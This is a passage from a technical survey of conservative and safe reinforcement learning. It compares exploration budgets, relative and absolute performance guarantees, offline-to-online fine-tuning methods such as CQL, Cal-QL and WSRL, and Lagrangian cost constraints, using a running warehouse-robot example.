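StepMix and EpsMix both explore while keeping the expected return above a floor. StepMix follows the baseline for the first part of an episode and an optimistic policy for the rest. It switches as early as it can while a lower confidence bound on the return stays above the floor, and occasionally switches one step earlier. EpsMix chooses one of the two policies at random before each episode and runs it throughout. Suppose the lower bounds are 8 points for the baseline and 4 for the optimistic policy, and the floor is 7.2. EpsMix can then run the optimistic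 policy in 20% of episodes, since 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.2. In those episodes, the expected return may be as low as 4, because the floor applies only to the weighted average of the two policies. A long record of good episodes doesn't raise the 20% share unless the new data also raise the lower bounds.

The condition again adds to the regret without multiplying it. Let κ be the gap between the baseline's return and the floor, and Δ the gap between the optimal return and the baseline's. For small κ, the main extra term is proportional to Δ/κ². The corresponding term in a known lower bound for the weaker, cumulative condition is Δ/(κ(κ + Δ)). Li and colleagues call their result near-optimal, which is reasonable if κ isn't much smaller than Δ. But the ratio between the two terms is 1 + Δ/κ, which is 21 when Δ = 2 and κ = 0.1. The stricter condition may make this extra regret unavoidable, or a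 better proof may reduce it.

The experiments with StepMix and EpsMix were small, with at most five states and episodes of three steps. Both algorithms converged to the optimal policy without ever falling below the performance floor, while an unconstrained algorithm fell below it early. Of two older algorithms with general safety constraints, DOPE began exploring sooner than StepMix and EpsMix but had much higher regret, and OptPess-LP never left the baseline. StepMix and EpsMix also worked about as well when a pessimistic offline algorithm had learned the baseline from 5,000 or 8,000 logged episodes.

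*Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives each episode its own exploration budget. Its algorithm overrides the exploratory policy whenever the episode might otherwise do too much worse than it would under a conservative policy estimated from the data so far. On sepsis and HIV treatment tasks, the algorithm learned while keeping every patient's results good relative to the baseline.

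*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) are stricter still, requiring every action to earn at least (1 − α) times the baseline's reward in that round. The learner can then never try an arm that might earn nothing, unless it can find out about that arm indirectly. Both papers assume that rewards depend linearly on known features, so safe actions also provide information about untried ones.

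### Checking the budget without a model

CUCRL2 and StepMix need a model of every state and action, which is impractical for a robot with continuous sensor readings. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) replaces the model with importance sampling, the reweighting method also used in one-off tests of a candidate policy. Before each episode, its algorithm, COPTIMIST, reweights all earlier episodes to estimate the return of every policy it has run and of the new candidate. It subtracts a margin of error from each estimate and runs the candidate only if the results add up to at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total return.

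To keep the importance weights from growing too large, COPTIMIST divides by the probability of an episode under the whole mixture of past policies and caps the resulting weight. The proof still requires enough overlap among all the policies COPTIMIST might consider. Under that assumption, the condition holds with high probability and adds only a slowly growing term to the regret.

On a small grid task with α = 0.1, both COPTIMIST and a model-based rival always met the condition, and the rival had lower regret. On a continuous version of Mountain Car, where the rival can't run, COPTIMIST did almost as well as its unconstrained version. However, for this test Daoudi and colleagues allowed a 50% loss and capped the margins of error by hand, because the theoretical margins made learning too slow. COPTIMIST still never broke the condition, but its proof doesn't cover the capped margins.

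For larger problems, they use neural networks to estimate the returns and treat the disagreement between several estimates as the margin of error. On two simulated walking robots, with α = 0.2, the learner met the condition "most of the time". The estimates tended to be too high, so the learner had to aim for a smaller loss than allowed. This result comes without a guarantee, but it is the most relevant one for anyone hoping to explore conservatively with a large neural network.

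### When the baseline itself gets worse

All of these budgets are defined relative to the baseline, so they depend on how the baseline performs when the environment changes. Suppose the operator of the earlier bandit, with μ₀ = 0.8 and α = 0.1, certified a floor of 0.72 per round, and a change in the environment then lowers the baseline's average to 0.6. Relative to the current baseline, the condition requires only 90% of 0.6, or 0.54, so a learner that earns 0.55 satisfies it despite being well below the certified floor. A learner that never explored would also miss the floor, because the baseline earns only 0.6.

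The problem doesn't show up in the budget either, because the baseline's reward and the floor have fallen by the same proportion. One hundred baseline rounds still allow 11 rounds with no reward, for an average of 0.54 over the 111 rounds.

A *relative guarantee* limits how far the learner's performance falls below the baseline's in the present environment, while an *absolute guarantee* keeps it above a fixed number. In a fixed environment, a designer can convert one into the other because the baseline's average never changes. Garcelon and colleagues and Daoudi and colleagues consider this case. Wu and colleagues also prove a version in which the other arms' rewards can change arbitrarily, but regret is higher and the default arm's reward is still a constant μ₀. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), by contrast, the required minimum changes with the baseline's expected reward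 in each round, so the guarantee is relative.

Guarantees relative to a baseline can hold even when losses change arbitrarily from round to round. In this setting, *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows how to keep the learner's expected total loss within a term of order log T of the baseline's. This is much tighter than a percentage guarantee. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that the (1 − α) condition permits a loss that grows in proportion to time, which at α = 0.1 comes to 800 points over 10,000 rounds of the example.

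The DUET algorithm mixes a learning algorithm with the baseline. It doubles the learner's share once the learner's estimated advantage over the baseline is large enough, and restarts more cautiously if the learner's regret exceeds a limit. The gains from earlier phases offset possible losses in the latest one. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) extends this type of protection to delayed feedback.

However, the baseline must already try every option occasionally. DUET learns about routes made up of several aisles, so the baseline needs to use each aisle sometimes, but not every possible route. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) explains why, using a baseline that always takes the same action. To keep its loss within a constant of that baseline's, the learner has to copy it nearly every time and never finds out whether another action is better. A pessimistic policy that never enters the shortcut is this kind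 of baseline, so the operator has to accept a larger loss, such as the one α allows, or give up on exploring.

### Keeping an absolute limit

With an absolute floor, a decline in the baseline can stop exploration altogether. Suppose the learner has saved 8 points when the baseline's average drops to 0.6, while the floor stays at 0.72. Each baseline round then uses up 0.12 points, so the reserve runs out in the 67th round even if the learner never explores. After that, a learner that measures its budget correctly cannot try any untested arm, although finding a better one may be the only way back above the floor.

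Conservative UCB in its basic form wouldn't detect the change, because it credits every default round with the stored value of 0.8. After 100 rounds in the new environment, it would calculate a budget of 16 points when the true figure was −4. StepMix estimates returns from data, and it runs the baseline if no policy clears its floor. This fallback is sensible when the only problem is a lack of data, but it can't bring returns back up to the floor once the baseline itself has fallen below it.

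Absolute limits are easier to keep if only the rewards change. The method in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) keeps the expected cost within its limit in every episode, with high probability, even if rewards change arbitrarily, as long as the transitions and the distribution of costs stay fixed. Like EpsMix, it chooses at random between a known safe policy and an exploratory one. If the limit is 20, the safe policy costs at most 18, and the exploratory policy might cost 26, the learner can explore in 25% of episodes. With a safe policy that costs only 8, it could explore in 67%.

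Their algorithm therefore first searches for a safer fallback policy, staying within the limits as it does. If the original policy is σ below the limit and the safest possible one is σ_max below it, regret over T episodes falls from order √T/σ to √T/σ_max + 1/(σσ_max), ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem. They prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence on T, σ and σ_max. So a more cautious fallback policy can speed up learning, although it earns less reward whenever it runs.

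*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that uses a pessimistic policy as its fallback and can switch to it in the middle of an episode. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then returning to the fallback. If the sum reaches the limit, the fallback takes over. For example, with a limit of 20, a robot that has accumulated a cost of 12 can take an action if the estimate is 7, but not if it is 10.

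Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode. It was safer and performed better than competing methods on standard simulated tasks, and they also ran it on real hardware. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe in every environment the designers initially considered plausible, and that the true dynamics stay fixed and within the estimated bounds. A forklift route introduced later can invalidate both assumptions.

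*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) allows rewards, constraint signals and transitions to change, and proves zero constraint violation if the total change over the run is limited. Its regret bound grows as K^(4/5) with the number of episodes K, instead of √K. For 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants, that is about 1,600 instead of 100.

| Work | Guarantee | What may change |
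|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Relative to a constant default arm | Other arms' rewards, in one version |
| Garcelon and colleagues, Daoudi and colleagues | Relative, cumulative | Nothing |
| Hu and colleagues | Relative, cumulative | All losses |
| Li and colleagues | Absolute, every episode | Nothing |
| Zuo and Stradi | Absolute, every episode | Losses, but not costs or transitions |
| Wendl and colleagues | Absolute, every episode | Nothing |
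| *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* | Absolute | Everything, within a limited total |

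## What happens when a pessimistic policy is fine-tuned online?

In offline-to-online fine-tuning, designers train a policy on recorded data and then let it keep learning from its own live experience. A pessimistic policy often gets worse before it gets better, even when nothing in its environment has changed. Most research on updating a pretrained policy sets no exploration budget, which is a limit on how much a robot may lose while it tries new actions.

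### Why performance drops at first

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a well-known way to train a pessimistic critic. It minimises the critic's prediction error plus a penalty:

w · (average estimate for the policy's actions − average estimate for the logged actions).

The penalty guards against extrapolation by lowering the estimates of actions that the policy favours but the logs don't contain. It can also push the estimates far below the return that any real policy would earn. This does little harm offline, where only the ranking of the actions matters, but it becomes a problem once live returns arrive on their true scale.

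Suppose the main aisle earns the warehouse robot 8 points per trip, but the critic's estimate is 3.

1. The robot occasionally varies its route, and one day it drives through the loading yard, which earns 5 points.
2. Training on that trip moves the yard's estimate towards 5.
3. If the yard's estimate passes 3 before the main aisle's estimate has caught up, the next update shifts the policy towards the yard.
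4. The robot now earns 5 points instead of 8, until the main aisle's estimate has risen too.

With an accurate estimate of 8 for the main aisle, the yard would never have looked attractive.

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern on a simulated task where a robot arm picks up and places objects. CQL's success rate fell when fine-tuning began and recovered as the critic's estimates rose to their true range. The timing alone doesn't prove the explanation, but correcting the scale of the estimates in advance also reduced the drop.

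Pessimism can also spread through the critic's training targets. A critic usually learns by comparing its estimate with a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times its own estimate for the next step. Suppose every step earns 1 point and γ = 0.9, so the true value is 10, and the critic has learned this correctly for a familiar state. A live trip then leads from that state to one outside the logs, where the pessimistic estimate is 2. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so training pulls the correct estimate of 10 down towards 2.8, and the lower estimate then enters the targets for earlier states.

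Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, call this a "downward spiral". They found it most damaging when training no longer used the old logs, which would otherwise help correct the estimates. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL (a method that keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour) fell to nearly zero and never recovered. Both methods worked as intended when training continued to include the logs. Zhou and colleagues distinguish *unlearning*, a drop from which the policy may recover, from *forgetting*, which destroys the benefit of pretraining. They suspect that some unlearning is unavoidable where a small change in an action can turn success into failure.

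Fine-tuning can make the policy worse even when the critic's estimates have a sensible scale. Some offline methods choose actions partly by how often they appear in the logs, so the action the policy prefers may not have the highest estimate. An ordinary online algorithm follows only the estimates and may abandon that action as soon as it takes over. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) calls this an improvement mismatch, and calls the change in how the critic evaluates actions an evaluation mismatch. IQL has both problems. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), fine-tuning with IQL lowered performance in most of the simulated locomotion tasks, although earlier studies had reported gains. In a longer run on one of these tasks, Hopper, performance dropped sharply,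 then recovered and ended above its starting level after a million steps, so a shorter experiment would have shown only the drop.

### Keeping the penalty, or correcting its scale

The simplest remedy is to keep the penalty during fine-tuning. The penalty then applies to new actions as strongly as before, so the policy changes slowly. The drawback is that the policy is also slow to adopt good new actions.

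*ANCHOR* (2026) reports that, on four tasks, keeping CQL's penalty could lower final performance, while removing the old data could cause an early drop. It measures the early drop as the fall from the initial success rate to the lowest rate in the first 100,000 online steps, and final performance as the average success rate at the end of training. For a deployed robot, the early drop matters at least as much as final performance, but many papers report only final scores.

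Cal-QL, the method from Nakamoto and colleagues, keeps the penalty but limits how far it can push. It requires the critic's average estimate for the policy's actions to be at least the value of a reference policy, normally the one that produced the logs:

average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions ≥ V_ref(s).

Here Q is the critic's estimate and V_ref is the reference policy's value, which designers can estimate from logged returns. The change to CQL takes one line of code. Wherever the penalty would push down Q(s, a), Cal-QL uses the larger of Q(s, a) and V_ref(s), so lowering an estimate below V_ref(s) does not reduce the penalty any further.

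If the logged trips averaged 7 points, the main aisle's estimate should stay at about 7 or more, so the robot should no longer prefer the loading yard at 5. It could still switch to a route worth 7.5 for a while, but it would then lose half a point per trip instead of three.

In 2023, Cal-QL beat the best methods then available on 9 of 11 tasks. Zhou and colleagues later found that its performance also drops when training no longer includes the logs, though less severely than CQL's. A neural network also cannot enforce Cal-QL's condition in every state, and a change in the environment would make the reference value outdated. If a new forklift route has cut the main aisle's return to 4, an estimate of 7 is too high. This overestimate is easier to correct than an underestimate, because the robot keeps using the aisle and collecting data that can correct the estimate.

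### Old data, fresh data

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) skips pessimistic pretraining and uses the logs directly. It starts with an untrained network and builds each training batch from equal parts of old and new data. If the robot has 100,000 logged steps and 500 new ones, random sampling from the combined data would make the new steps about 0.5% of each batch instead of half.

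RLPD needs some other protection against extrapolation, so it uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic so that no estimate can exceed the size of the final layer's weights. Estimates for unfamiliar actions may still be wrong, but they can't grow without limit. In 2023, RLPD outperformed earlier methods by a factor of up to 2.5 without any offline pretraining, which weakened the case for pretraining. But a robot that starts with an untrained network would drive almost at random at first, so RLPD can't be used directly to update a deployed robot.

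WSRL, the method from Zhou and colleagues, keeps the pretrained policy and critic but discards the logs. It first runs the policy unchanged for 5,000 steps, then starts training on this fresh data, using a standard online algorithm without a pessimistic penalty. The warm-up gives the critic data on what the policy actually achieves in the states it visits, before any update can rely on the critic's errors.

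WSRL learned faster and usually reached higher final performance than methods that kept the logs, including Cal-QL and RLPD. Without the warm-up, results were worse or much more erratic. Using 5,000 steps from the old logs for the warm-up didn't work as well as collecting 5,000 new ones.

A warm-up could also help diagnose poor performance, a use that Zhou and colleagues don't pursue. The policy doesn't change during those 5,000 steps, so if performance is already below the certified level, the operator can look for an environment shift before training adds a policy shift. Later updates do change the policy, and WSRL still suffers an initial drop in performance, though it recovers quickly.

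Fresh data can also damage the policy directly. Some recent algorithms keep a separate model of the logged behaviour and use it to propose actions. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that once the logs are gone, further training makes this model imitate the agent's narrow recent experience. The proposed actions become less varied, so the critic evaluates fewer alternatives, which narrows the behaviour further. Freezing the behaviour model keeps old options available while the rest of the system learns, and it substantially improved fine-tuning for three algorithms across seven groups of tasks.

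### Rebuilding the critic before fine-tuning

Luo and colleagues correct the critic in three stages before the first live update. They first re-estimate the pretrained policy's value from the logs without a pessimistic penalty. This returns the value estimates to a realistic scale but can leave some unlogged actions overrated. In their tests, the performance of a policy trained with this critic alone fell sharply and never recovered.

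They therefore align the critic with the policy. In the version for a policy that chooses at random, the estimate for any action a may be no higher than

Q(s, a*) − t · ln( π(a*|s) / π(a|s) ),

where a* is the policy's favourite action and t is the weight that training gives to randomness. Suppose the policy takes the main aisle 90% of the time and the shortcut 10%, the main aisle's estimate is 8, and t = 1. The shortcut's estimate can then be at most 8 − ln 9 ≈ 5.8. An estimate of 10 comes down to 5.8, while an estimate of 5 stays where it is.

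Alignment protects the policy from the critic's mistakes but brings back some of the original pessimism. If the policy avoided the shortcut only because it lacked data, alignment lowers the critic's estimate of the shortcut's value for the same reason, and live experience has to raise it again.

The last stage is constrained fine-tuning, which penalises the policy's distance from the best policy found so far. The penalty's weight rises when the average distance between the two exceeds a limit. Because the best policy changes as training finds better ones, the policy's total change from its starting point has no fixed limit, as with TRPO.

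In one set of maze tasks from 2024, policies pretrained with IQL started at a score of about 56. Continued training with IQL lowered the score to 35.8, while training with the rebuilt critic and a version of PPO raised it to 86.3. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) goes further by briefly training a new critic on the logs instead of reusing an offline one. The rationale is that a new critic is inaccurate but has no systematic bias from long training on old data.

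### When each remedy works

WSRL relies on the pretrained policy and RLPD on the data. Each beats the other by a wide margin on some tasks. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) explain this by proposing that fine-tuning should protect whichever of the two is better. They compare the pretrained policy's return with the average return in the data and distinguish three regimes, in which the policy is superior, comparable or inferior to the data.

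They also split the best performance reached during fine-tuning into three parts:

best performance = prior + stability + plasticity.

The prior is the average return in the logs or the policy's return before fine-tuning, whichever is higher. Stability is the lowest return during fine-tuning minus the prior, so it is zero or negative. Plasticity is the highest return during fine-tuning minus the lowest. Suppose the logs average 7 points, and the policy starts at 8, drops to 5 and later reaches 9. The prior is then 8, stability is −3 and plasticity is 4, which add up to the highest return, 9.

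This equation holds for any run because the lowest return cancels out, so it can't be evidence for the theory. It also ignores the order of events. A policy that climbs from 8 to 9 and then collapses to 2 has a best performance of 9 and a plasticity of 7, even though the collapse came after the peak. The stability term is the most important one for safety.

The main test of the theory is whether the regime predicts which kind of method works better. Li and colleagues combined 21 task-dataset pairs with three pretraining algorithms, giving 63 settings, and ran each with ten random seeds. In every setting, they compared the best method that protects the policy with the best method that reuses the data. The methods that protect the policy were a 5,000-step warm-up and a retained penalty. The methods that reuse the data mixed in old data, either keeping the pretrained network or resetting it.

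| Which type of method did better | Policy superior | Comparable | Policy inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-centred | **24** | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | **2** | 3 |
| Data-centred | 2 | 4 | **19** |

The predictions, in bold, were right in 45 of the 63 settings, one category away in 15, and the opposite of the result in three. A rule that always favoured the policy-centred methods would have been right in only 27, so comparing returns clearly helps to predict the result. The comparison was least useful in the eight comparable settings, where the differences were mostly small.

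A deployed pessimistic policy will usually belong to the superior regime, because its designers are unlikely to have replaced the old behaviour with something worse. In that regime, the warm-up beat the retained penalty in 27 of 32 settings. The penalty protected better against an early drop but performed better overall only when the policy was already close to optimal. In the inferior regime, resetting the network often helped, but it destroys initial performance, which is acceptable in a simulator but hardly so in a working warehouse.

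Offline training can reduce a policy's plasticity before deployment. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the fraction of active units in a network kept falling with further offline training, even after offline performance had largely levelled off. Policies with more active units gained more online, while those trained offline for one or two million steps barely improved. Offline scores alone would therefore give no reason to stop training earlier.

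Li and colleagues used the same environment before and after deployment, so policy shift alone caused every drop they measured. Their rule is harder to apply after an environment shift, because the average return in the logs was measured under the old conditions. The operator can measure the deployed policy's current return by running it, but has no equally current baseline for comparison.

### When the environment has changed

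*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies on logs from simulated walking and running robots, then fine-tunes them in a changed environment. Gravity increases from 9.8 to 11.5, friction rises by 20%, noise is added, and the rewards for moving forward and saving effort change.

One experiment tested how much the initial degree of pessimism matters. For each of four datasets, one optimistic and one pessimistic policy were chosen before the online task was examined. The optimistic policy had a high predicted reward, and the pessimistic one kept to actions for which the learned model had low uncertainty. Each policy was then fine-tuned for 100,000 steps. The table gives the scores after fine-tuning, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

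| Robot and logs | Same task: pessimistic | Same task: optimistic | Changed task: pessimistic | Changed task: optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 56.1 | 48.4 | 12.8 | 57.6 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 85.9 | 56.2 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| Hopper, random | 100.6 | 45.7 | 31.6 | 74.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 102.2 | 78.6 | 37.7 | 86.5 |
| Mean | 86.2 | 57.2 | 33.8 | 68.2 |

The pessimistic policy won all four comparisons on the same task and lost all four on the changed one. This fits the idea that pessimism ties a policy to the conditions in its logs. But one of the four losses was nearly a tie, and the comparison has no error margins. In three of the four cases, the optimistic policy did better on the changed task than on the original, although the changed task was meant to be harder. Dynamics and rewards also changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The pessimism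 here was about gaps in the data. A robust policy whose uncertainty set included stronger gravity might have done better.

HiP3 keeps several policies because nobody knows in advance which task the robot will face. It scores each policy separately on predicted reward and on confidence, and trains a pool of 100 policies with different balances between the two. Each policy then runs once on the new task, for up to 500 steps, and the best five become candidates for fine-tuning.

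At every step, a selector gives each candidate k a score that depends on the current state s, written as a list of numbers:

score = θ_k · s + ω · √( sᵀ A_k⁻¹ s ).

The first term predicts the immediate reward from the candidate's record in similar states. The second, weighted by ω, is an uncertainty bonus that is large when the candidate has rarely run in such states. The highest-scoring candidate acts, and only that candidate receives an update. On the changed tasks, the most-used candidate acted on 42% of steps on average, so the system switched between candidates.

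Over twelve datasets, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on unchanged tasks and 77.3 on changed ones, while Cal-QL fell from 65.7 to 44.3. An algorithm with no pretraining averaged 71.9 and 59.4, higher than the policies pretrained with Cal-QL in both settings. Under a stronger shift, with gravity at 13.5, HiP3 averaged 66.1 over six datasets and WSRL averaged 52.9.

However, HiP3's selection process is itself a problem for a certified system. The initial ranking can take up to 50,000 live steps, which the 100,000-step budget doesn't include, and it runs every policy in the pool, including the most optimistic. Ranking the policies from the logs avoids these trials and lowers the average score on four changed tasks only slightly, from 82.1 to 78.4. But the selector still gives a bonus to uncertain candidates, and it uses only the immediate reward, so it can favour a policy whose next step has a high reward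 but leads to a bad state.

HiP3's score also drops at first. Averaged over four datasets, it fell by 12.7 on the changed tasks, about as much as Cal-QL's, and by 7.9 on the unchanged tasks, more than twice Cal-QL's drop of 3.4. Across 24 runs, the median time to recover was 12,000 steps and the longest was 38,000. That is quick in a simulator, but if the warehouse robot made 50 trips a day with ten decisions each, 12,000 steps would take 24 days. The researchers recommend safeguards such as keeping the offline policy as a fallback.

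### Choosing which policy to fine-tune

HiP3 divides its online steps among candidates as it runs, but an operator may also have to decide whether a policy is worth fine-tuning. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, treat this as a problem of allocating a limited number of live steps. They trained 16 candidates for each of 16 datasets, using four algorithms with four settings each.

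The method starts with a ranking of candidate policies from off-policy evaluation. In each round, it fine-tunes one candidate for 10,000 steps and evaluates it for another 10,000. A simple time-series model then uses that candidate's results to simulate its future returns, and the method takes the 95th percentile as an optimistic forecast. If this forecast falls below another candidate's, the method switches to that candidate. At the end, it returns the policy with the best measured result at any point, so it doesn't return one that fine-tuning has ruined.

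The table shows average scores, where 100 is the best result that perfect foresight could have achieved with the same budget.

| Approach | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trust off-policy evaluation, no fine-tuning | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tune that same policy | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Test all candidates live, no fine-tuning | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Switch between candidates | 85.0 | 82.6 |

Most of the benefit came from choosing a good policy, and fine-tuning added much less. On one dataset for a walking robot, fine-tuning the policy that off-policy evaluation had picked lowered its score from 22.7 to 6.1, while another candidate would have scored 100 without fine-tuning. But on a dataset of random hopping, no pretrained policy scored well, and fine-tuning was the only way to improve. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also divides live steps among candidates,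 likewise leaves the choice of algorithm open because no method is best in every environment.

These scores describe the policy chosen at the end and leave out any harm that poor candidates might have done during the live tests. Each round uses half its steps only for testing. Bozkurt and colleagues justify their approach partly by pointing to changing environments, but their formal problem assumes that the live environment is the one that produced the logs.

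### Should offline training leave room to adapt?

Most of the remedies above are meant to loosen a policy that offline training has made too rigid. Ni and colleagues argue that designers should instead prevent the rigidity. If a policy is going to keep learning, offline training should produce an *adaptive policy prior*, a starting policy that uses a memory of recent experience, keeps uncertain actions available and corrects its own mistakes. They worry that an action with almost no probability after offline training may be very hard to recover later.

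A designer can train such a policy with a Bayesian method, which gives each environment a probability based on the logs and maximises the average return weighted by those probabilities, rather than the return in the worst environment. A policy with memory can then try an uncertain action early and use what it learns to choose later actions.

Suppose the shortcut earns either 10 or 4 points per trip, with equal probability, and a single trip reveals which. The main aisle earns 8. Over ten trips, a worst-case policy never leaves the main aisle and earns 80. An adaptive policy tries the shortcut once and then uses the better route. Its expected total is 7 + 9 × 9 = 88. If the shortcut earns 4, the adaptive policy earns only 4 + 9 × 8 = 76.

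The opposing view is that pessimism should remain the first principle, and the same numbers support it. On average, the adaptive policy is behind after the first trip and only level after the second. During the first hours of deployment, the operator has seen no live evidence and the policy has had no chance to correct a mistake. Later trips can make up a loss of four points, but nine good trips don't compensate for an injury. Ni and colleagues accept that conservatism suits high-stakes deployment and that some of it may remain necessary. They reply that an adaptive policy can also be averse to risk, and that too much caution at the start limits what the system can learn afterwards.

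The evidence so far doesn't settle the argument. Ni and colleagues cite proofs of concept in simple, bandit-like problems and acknowledge that few benchmarks measure whether a policy improves through interaction. The HiP3 comparison favours less pessimism after an environment shift, but its scores were measured after 100,000 steps and don't show which policy would have been safer on the first day. A designer could deploy the pessimistic policy first and hold more exploratory ones in reserve until there is evidence that conditions have changed. HiP3's pool could supply both kinds of policy, although its selector starts choosing among the candidates at the first step.

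### A high return is not a safety guarantee

None of the scores above shows that a fine-tuned policy is safe. They measure returns or success rates, and a policy can raise its return by taking more risks. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the robot to drive faster, which adds 1 point per trip but raises the collision rate from 1% to 4%. If each collision subtracts 10 points, the average return still rises by 0.7, so the learning curve shows only an improvement.

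Fine-tuning under a separate cost limit addresses this problem directly, but good results under the new conditions don't show that the policy still works under the old ones. The original certificate also doesn't apply to the fine-tuned policy. The test of 299 trips without a collision could certify the fine-tuned robot, but only if training stopped during those trips, because every update produces a different policy.

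## How can safety constraints be kept while the policy is learning?

A designer can put a safety constraint in the learning objective, so that training steers the policy away from harm, or let the policy change freely and use a runtime filter to replace any action predicted to be unsafe. Training on the objective responds to harm after it has happened, whatever the cause, while a filter can prevent harm, but only if its model of the danger is right.

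### A price on cost

The usual way to build a cost limit into the objective is to put a price on cost. With expected return R(π), expected cost C(π) and cost limit d, a *Lagrangian method* solves

min over λ ≥ 0 of ( max over π of [ R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) ] ).

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the number of reward points subtracted for each unit of cost. Suppose driving fast earns the warehouse robot 1 extra point per trip but adds 0.5 units of expected cost. At λ = 1, driving fast is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, so training encourages it, but at λ = 3 it is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points, so training discourages it.

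Nobody knows the right price beforehand, so the algorithm adjusts it after each batch of experience:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − d),

with zero as the minimum. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which weights cost against reward, can start far from the right value online if it is carried over from offline training. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024), an offline algorithm ended with λ at about 1,500 on BallCircle, a simulated task with a cost limit of 20, while online training needed about 0.65. Pessimism is a likely reason, because the offline multiplier has to balance reward and cost estimates that the algorithm is designed to distort.

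With a penalty weight of 1,500, an action with an expected cost of just 0.01 must earn 15 extra points to be worth taking, so the policy hardly explores. With a step size of 0.001 and a measured cost of zero, the weight falls by 0.02 per update and takes about 75,000 updates to reach 0.65. Starting the weight at zero is faster but more dangerous. If the cost is 40, the weight takes 33 updates to reach 0.65. At three episodes per update, the rate Chen and colleagues used, the robot spends about 100 episodes with too small a penalty on harm.

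### Correcting the estimates and the price

Marvel, the method from Chen and colleagues, corrects the critics before fine-tuning and the price during it.

Most logged actions have zero cost, so the critic that estimates cost gives familiar actions very low estimates, while pessimistic training makes it give unfamiliar actions high ones. A policy that follows these estimates stays close to the logged behavior. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained policy directly on BallCircle, its cost was zero after 100 updates, but its reward had fallen from 166 to 55.

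Marvel's *value pre-alignment* re-estimates the pretrained policy's reward and cost from the logs without the pessimistic penalty, much like the first stage of the method from Luo and colleagues. The policy itself doesn't change. After K rounds, the error in each critic is at most

(error from limited data) / (1 − γ) + γ^K × (initial error).

With γ = 0.99, 500 rounds remove more than 99% of the initial error. The other term remains, and the proof requires the logs to cover the situations the policy encounters.

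Chen and colleagues checked the critics by measuring the correlation between the ranking of the critics' estimates and the ranking of actual outcomes, where 1 means the same order. On BallCircle, pre-alignment raised the correlation for cost from 0.17 to 0.83 for situations in the logs. For random situations it rose only from −0.25 to 0.36, and on another task, CarRun, only to 0.13. The cost estimates are therefore least reliable outside the logged situations, where they are most likely to be needed as the policy changes. The aligned critics also tend to be too optimistic about unfamiliar actions. Chen and colleagues welcome this because it encourages exploration, but the operator of a certified robot might not want that exploration.

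Marvel then sets the weight on the safety cost (the Lagrange multiplier) with a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that adds three terms. The proportional term responds to the current excess over the limit, the integral term to the accumulated excess, and the derivative term to a recent rise in the safety cost. The ordinary multiplier update uses only the integral term.

Suppose the cost has just risen from 30 to 40, the limit is 20, and the proportional, integral and derivative terms have weights of 0.02, 0.001 and 0.01. Ignoring smoothing, the new Lagrange multiplier is 0.02 × 20 + 0.001 × 20 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.52. The integral term alone would have given 0.02. Marvel also adapts the weights, so the controller responds more strongly when the cost is above the limit and more gently when it is below.

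Chen and colleagues tested Marvel on ten simulated tasks. The table gives reward / cost for the six tasks in their main results, all with a cost limit of 20.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Direct fine-tuning, end | Marvel, a fifth of the way | Marvel, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11 | 177 / 18.5 | 580 / 19.2 | 604 / 19.8 |
| BallRun | 262 / 3 | 132 / 23.0 | 276 / 5.8 | 307 / 5.5 |
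| CarCircle | 265 / 14 | 142 / 24.1 | 331 / 18.8 | 341 / 19.5 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72 | 391 / 16.9 | 538 / 17.0 | 548 / 18.2 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17 | 974 / 15.4 | 1,344 / 19.2 | 1,545 / 20.0 |

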